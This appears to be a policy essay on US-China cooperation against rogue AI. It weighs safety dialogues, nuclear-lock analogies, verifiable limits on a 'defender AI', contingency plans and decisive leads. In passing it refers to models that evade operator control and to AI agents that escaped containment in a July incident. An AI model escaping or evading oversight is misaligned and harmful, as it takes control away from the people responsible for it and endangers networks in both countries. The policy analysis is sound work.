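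The two sides could compare ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. Sheehan acknowledges that knowing how to test for an ability is sometimes close to knowing how to build it. He would accept sharing a technique that made an adversary's model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, but would keep discussions more general if the balance were worse. China could contribute its experience of regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

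Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation shows whether officials have thought seriously about a risk, which is some evidence of what they will do. He doesn't ask either side to trust the other's promises. Without any such contact, he argues, leaders will assume the other side is neglecting safety to win the race.

Parallel work would deal with rogue AI where it starts and give each country less reason to send a defender into the other's networks. Self-interest should provide much of the motive, because an escaped agent may well do its first damage at home, as the July agents did. But governments that act only from self-interest will do too little. Suppose a safeguard costs 6 and would prevent damage worth 10, half at home and half abroad. A government that counts only its own losses won't buy the safeguard, because it would gain only 5. An agreement that committed both sides to buy it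 would leave both better off, so Sheehan's bonus has some value even when neither side is hostile.

Sheehan's remedy corrects the belief that the other side is reckless, but not the belief that it is hostile, so the fear of deliberate use is harder to remove. In the first section's example, a rival that would lose 100 if someone misused a defender AI builds a counter-system once it thinks the chance of misuse is above 5 per cent. If the rival puts the total chance of harm at 20 per cent, with 4 points from accidents and 16 from a deliberate attack, perfect safety work on the other side would remove only the 4 points, and the rival would still build the counter-system. The rival's visits might even raise the other 16, if they convinced it that the owner's engineers had the defender under excellent control.

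### What Moscow learned about nuclear locks

The usual example of sharing safety technology with an adversary is the permissive action link, a coded lock for nuclear weapons. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe, where sometimes only a few American guards controlled an allied crew's access to a bomb. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks at a public conference in Michigan, and American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. Moscow seems to have received mostly the idea and the reasons for it. There is little public evidence that Washington handed over designs, and it never shared codes. The United States gave Russia much more practical help after the Soviet collapse, including armoured blankets and safer railcars for moving warheads.

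Washington was less generous with other countries. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons but had declined to share the locks, partly because some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from them. The same concern kept the Clinton administration from sharing the technology with China in the early 1990s. Pakistani officials, for their part, suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads.

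An AI laboratory would have similar doubts about containment software from a rival, because it is easy to hide a switch in software. Sharing the principle avoids this problem, since the recipient builds its own version. It would also satisfy Liu Chong's condition. A government could explain how to divide the keys to model weights among several officials, or how to check whether a test environment is really closed. If a Chinese laboratory used that advice to prevent an escape like the one in July, Americans would be safer too.

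But locks protect a weapon from thieves and disobedient officers. They don't stop the government that holds the codes from using it. Soviet locks made an unauthorised launch less likely, but the Kremlin could order an attack on the United States as easily as before. Similarly, locks on an American defender AI would reassure Beijing that a rogue employee could not send it into Chinese networks, but the president could still do so.

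Better containment might make an accident harder to explain. If both countries knew that American laboratories had excellent containment, an American AI agent inside a Chinese ministry would look more like an attack than it would today. Laboratories would still have good reason to improve, but the incident channel would matter more as containment got better.

### A leader that limits itself

Unilateral restraint comes closer to addressing the fear of deliberate use. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure rivals by limiting its own AI in ways they could check. With a defender, that might mean running it only on listed American networks and letting foreign observers confirm that its data centre had no fast connection abroad. The defender could not then pursue agents into other countries, but it could still have followed the July agents from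 Hugging Face to OpenAI, because both companies are American.

Such limits help the rival only as long as it believes in them. If the rival puts the chance of misuse at 20 per cent and the limits cut its possible loss from 100 to 20, its expected loss is 4 and it has no reason to spend 5 on a counter-system. Now let r be the chance, in the rival's view, that the owner has secretly removed the limits by the time of an attack. The expected loss becomes

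0.2 × [20 × (1 − r) + 100 × r] = 4 + 16r

This exceeds 5 once r is above 6.25 per cent, so the owner has to convince a suspicious rival that the chance of a secret change, or of a second defender without limits, is no more than about one in sixteen.

Showing that a second system doesn't exist is the hard part, as the history of biological weapons suggests. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without asking for anything in return. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were still working on theirs until he visited the former American sites in 1991. Soviet leaders may have had other reasons to continue, and they gained by cheating whatever they believed. Still, Nixon could show only which laboratories he had closed. An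 AI company could hide a second copy of a defender far more easily than the United States could have hidden a weapons plant.

Restraint works better when a rival can check it from outside. Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and seismometers could confirm that the test sites were quiet. The United States kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987. So a rival may not reciprocate even restraint it can check. But a government that limits its defender only to avoid alarming a rival needs a matching concession less than Gorbachev did.

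The other weakness is that a limit may not outlast the president who imposes it. Trump, who had two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Reagan could not bind his successors when he offered to share missile defence, and a limit that a president imposes without a treaty is even easier to drop. Physical limits last longer, because adding a fast connection or moving chips takes time and observers might notice the change.

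### Plans made in advance

RAND, an American research organisation, published a paper in 2026 on contingency frameworks for cooperation between the United States and China. These are arrangements that governments prepare in advance for use in an emergency. This answers part of McGuire's objection, because cooperation that neither government could defend at home today might be easy to defend after a rogue AI shut down hospitals in both countries.

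A joint plan for responding to a rogue AI could name the responsible officials on each side, set a format for describing hostile agents, and list the civilian networks that each country would disconnect at the other's request. It could also settle who would pay for mistakes, the kind of question that kept the joint warning centre in Moscow from opening. Lawyers could draft the plan now without committing either government to use it.

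But even with a plan, the two governments could not set up joint control during an attack. An attack may last only days, and engineers would need years to develop the sealed chips and testing methods that joint control requires. In an emergency the governments could share warnings, samples and lists of addresses, but they would have to build a jointly commanded defender beforehand, when neither felt much pressure to do so. An emergency might also begin with one country's agents in the other's networks, when the second government would be least willing to follow a cooperative plan.

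### A rival with a decisive lead

Supporters of joint control can reply that none of these steps would address the threat from a rival with a decisive lead. A country far ahead in AI could report every incident, publish its safety methods and secure its model weights, and still have a defender able to disable its rival's forces. Safety work might increase the threat, because a government is more likely to use a system it knows it can control.

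American officials also describe their country's AI lead as protection. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may sincerely mean defence, but Beijing has the same reason to worry about that lead as about a defender AI. Sheehan adds that the dialogue must not become a place where China trades safety measures for chips. As he argues, that would keep safety work from becoming a half-hearted concession, but it would also keep the subject that probably worries Beijing most out of the talks.

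Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might not be enough, and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. That might be when adapting is hardest, because a government with a decisive lead would gain little by giving its rival a veto. A rival that expected this would want the veto early, while the leader still needed something from it.

The reply is weaker than its supporters would like, however, because joint control of one defender would not remove a general lead either. The leading country would keep its better laboratories and larger supply of chips, and could use them to build a private defender stronger than the shared one. Preventing this would require inspections well beyond the shared defender. Unlike the smaller steps, joint control would give a rival a veto over one dangerous system, which would be most useful if nobody could quickly build a better one.

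How much the rival needs a veto depends on how far behind it is, and American estimates differ. McGuire thinks China is close enough to hope to catch up. If so, Beijing might reasonably accept warnings and safety talks for now and rely on its own laboratories for the rest. Bessent, speaking of chips, thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind". If he is right, Beijing has much more reason to fear an American defender, and Washington has less reason to share one.
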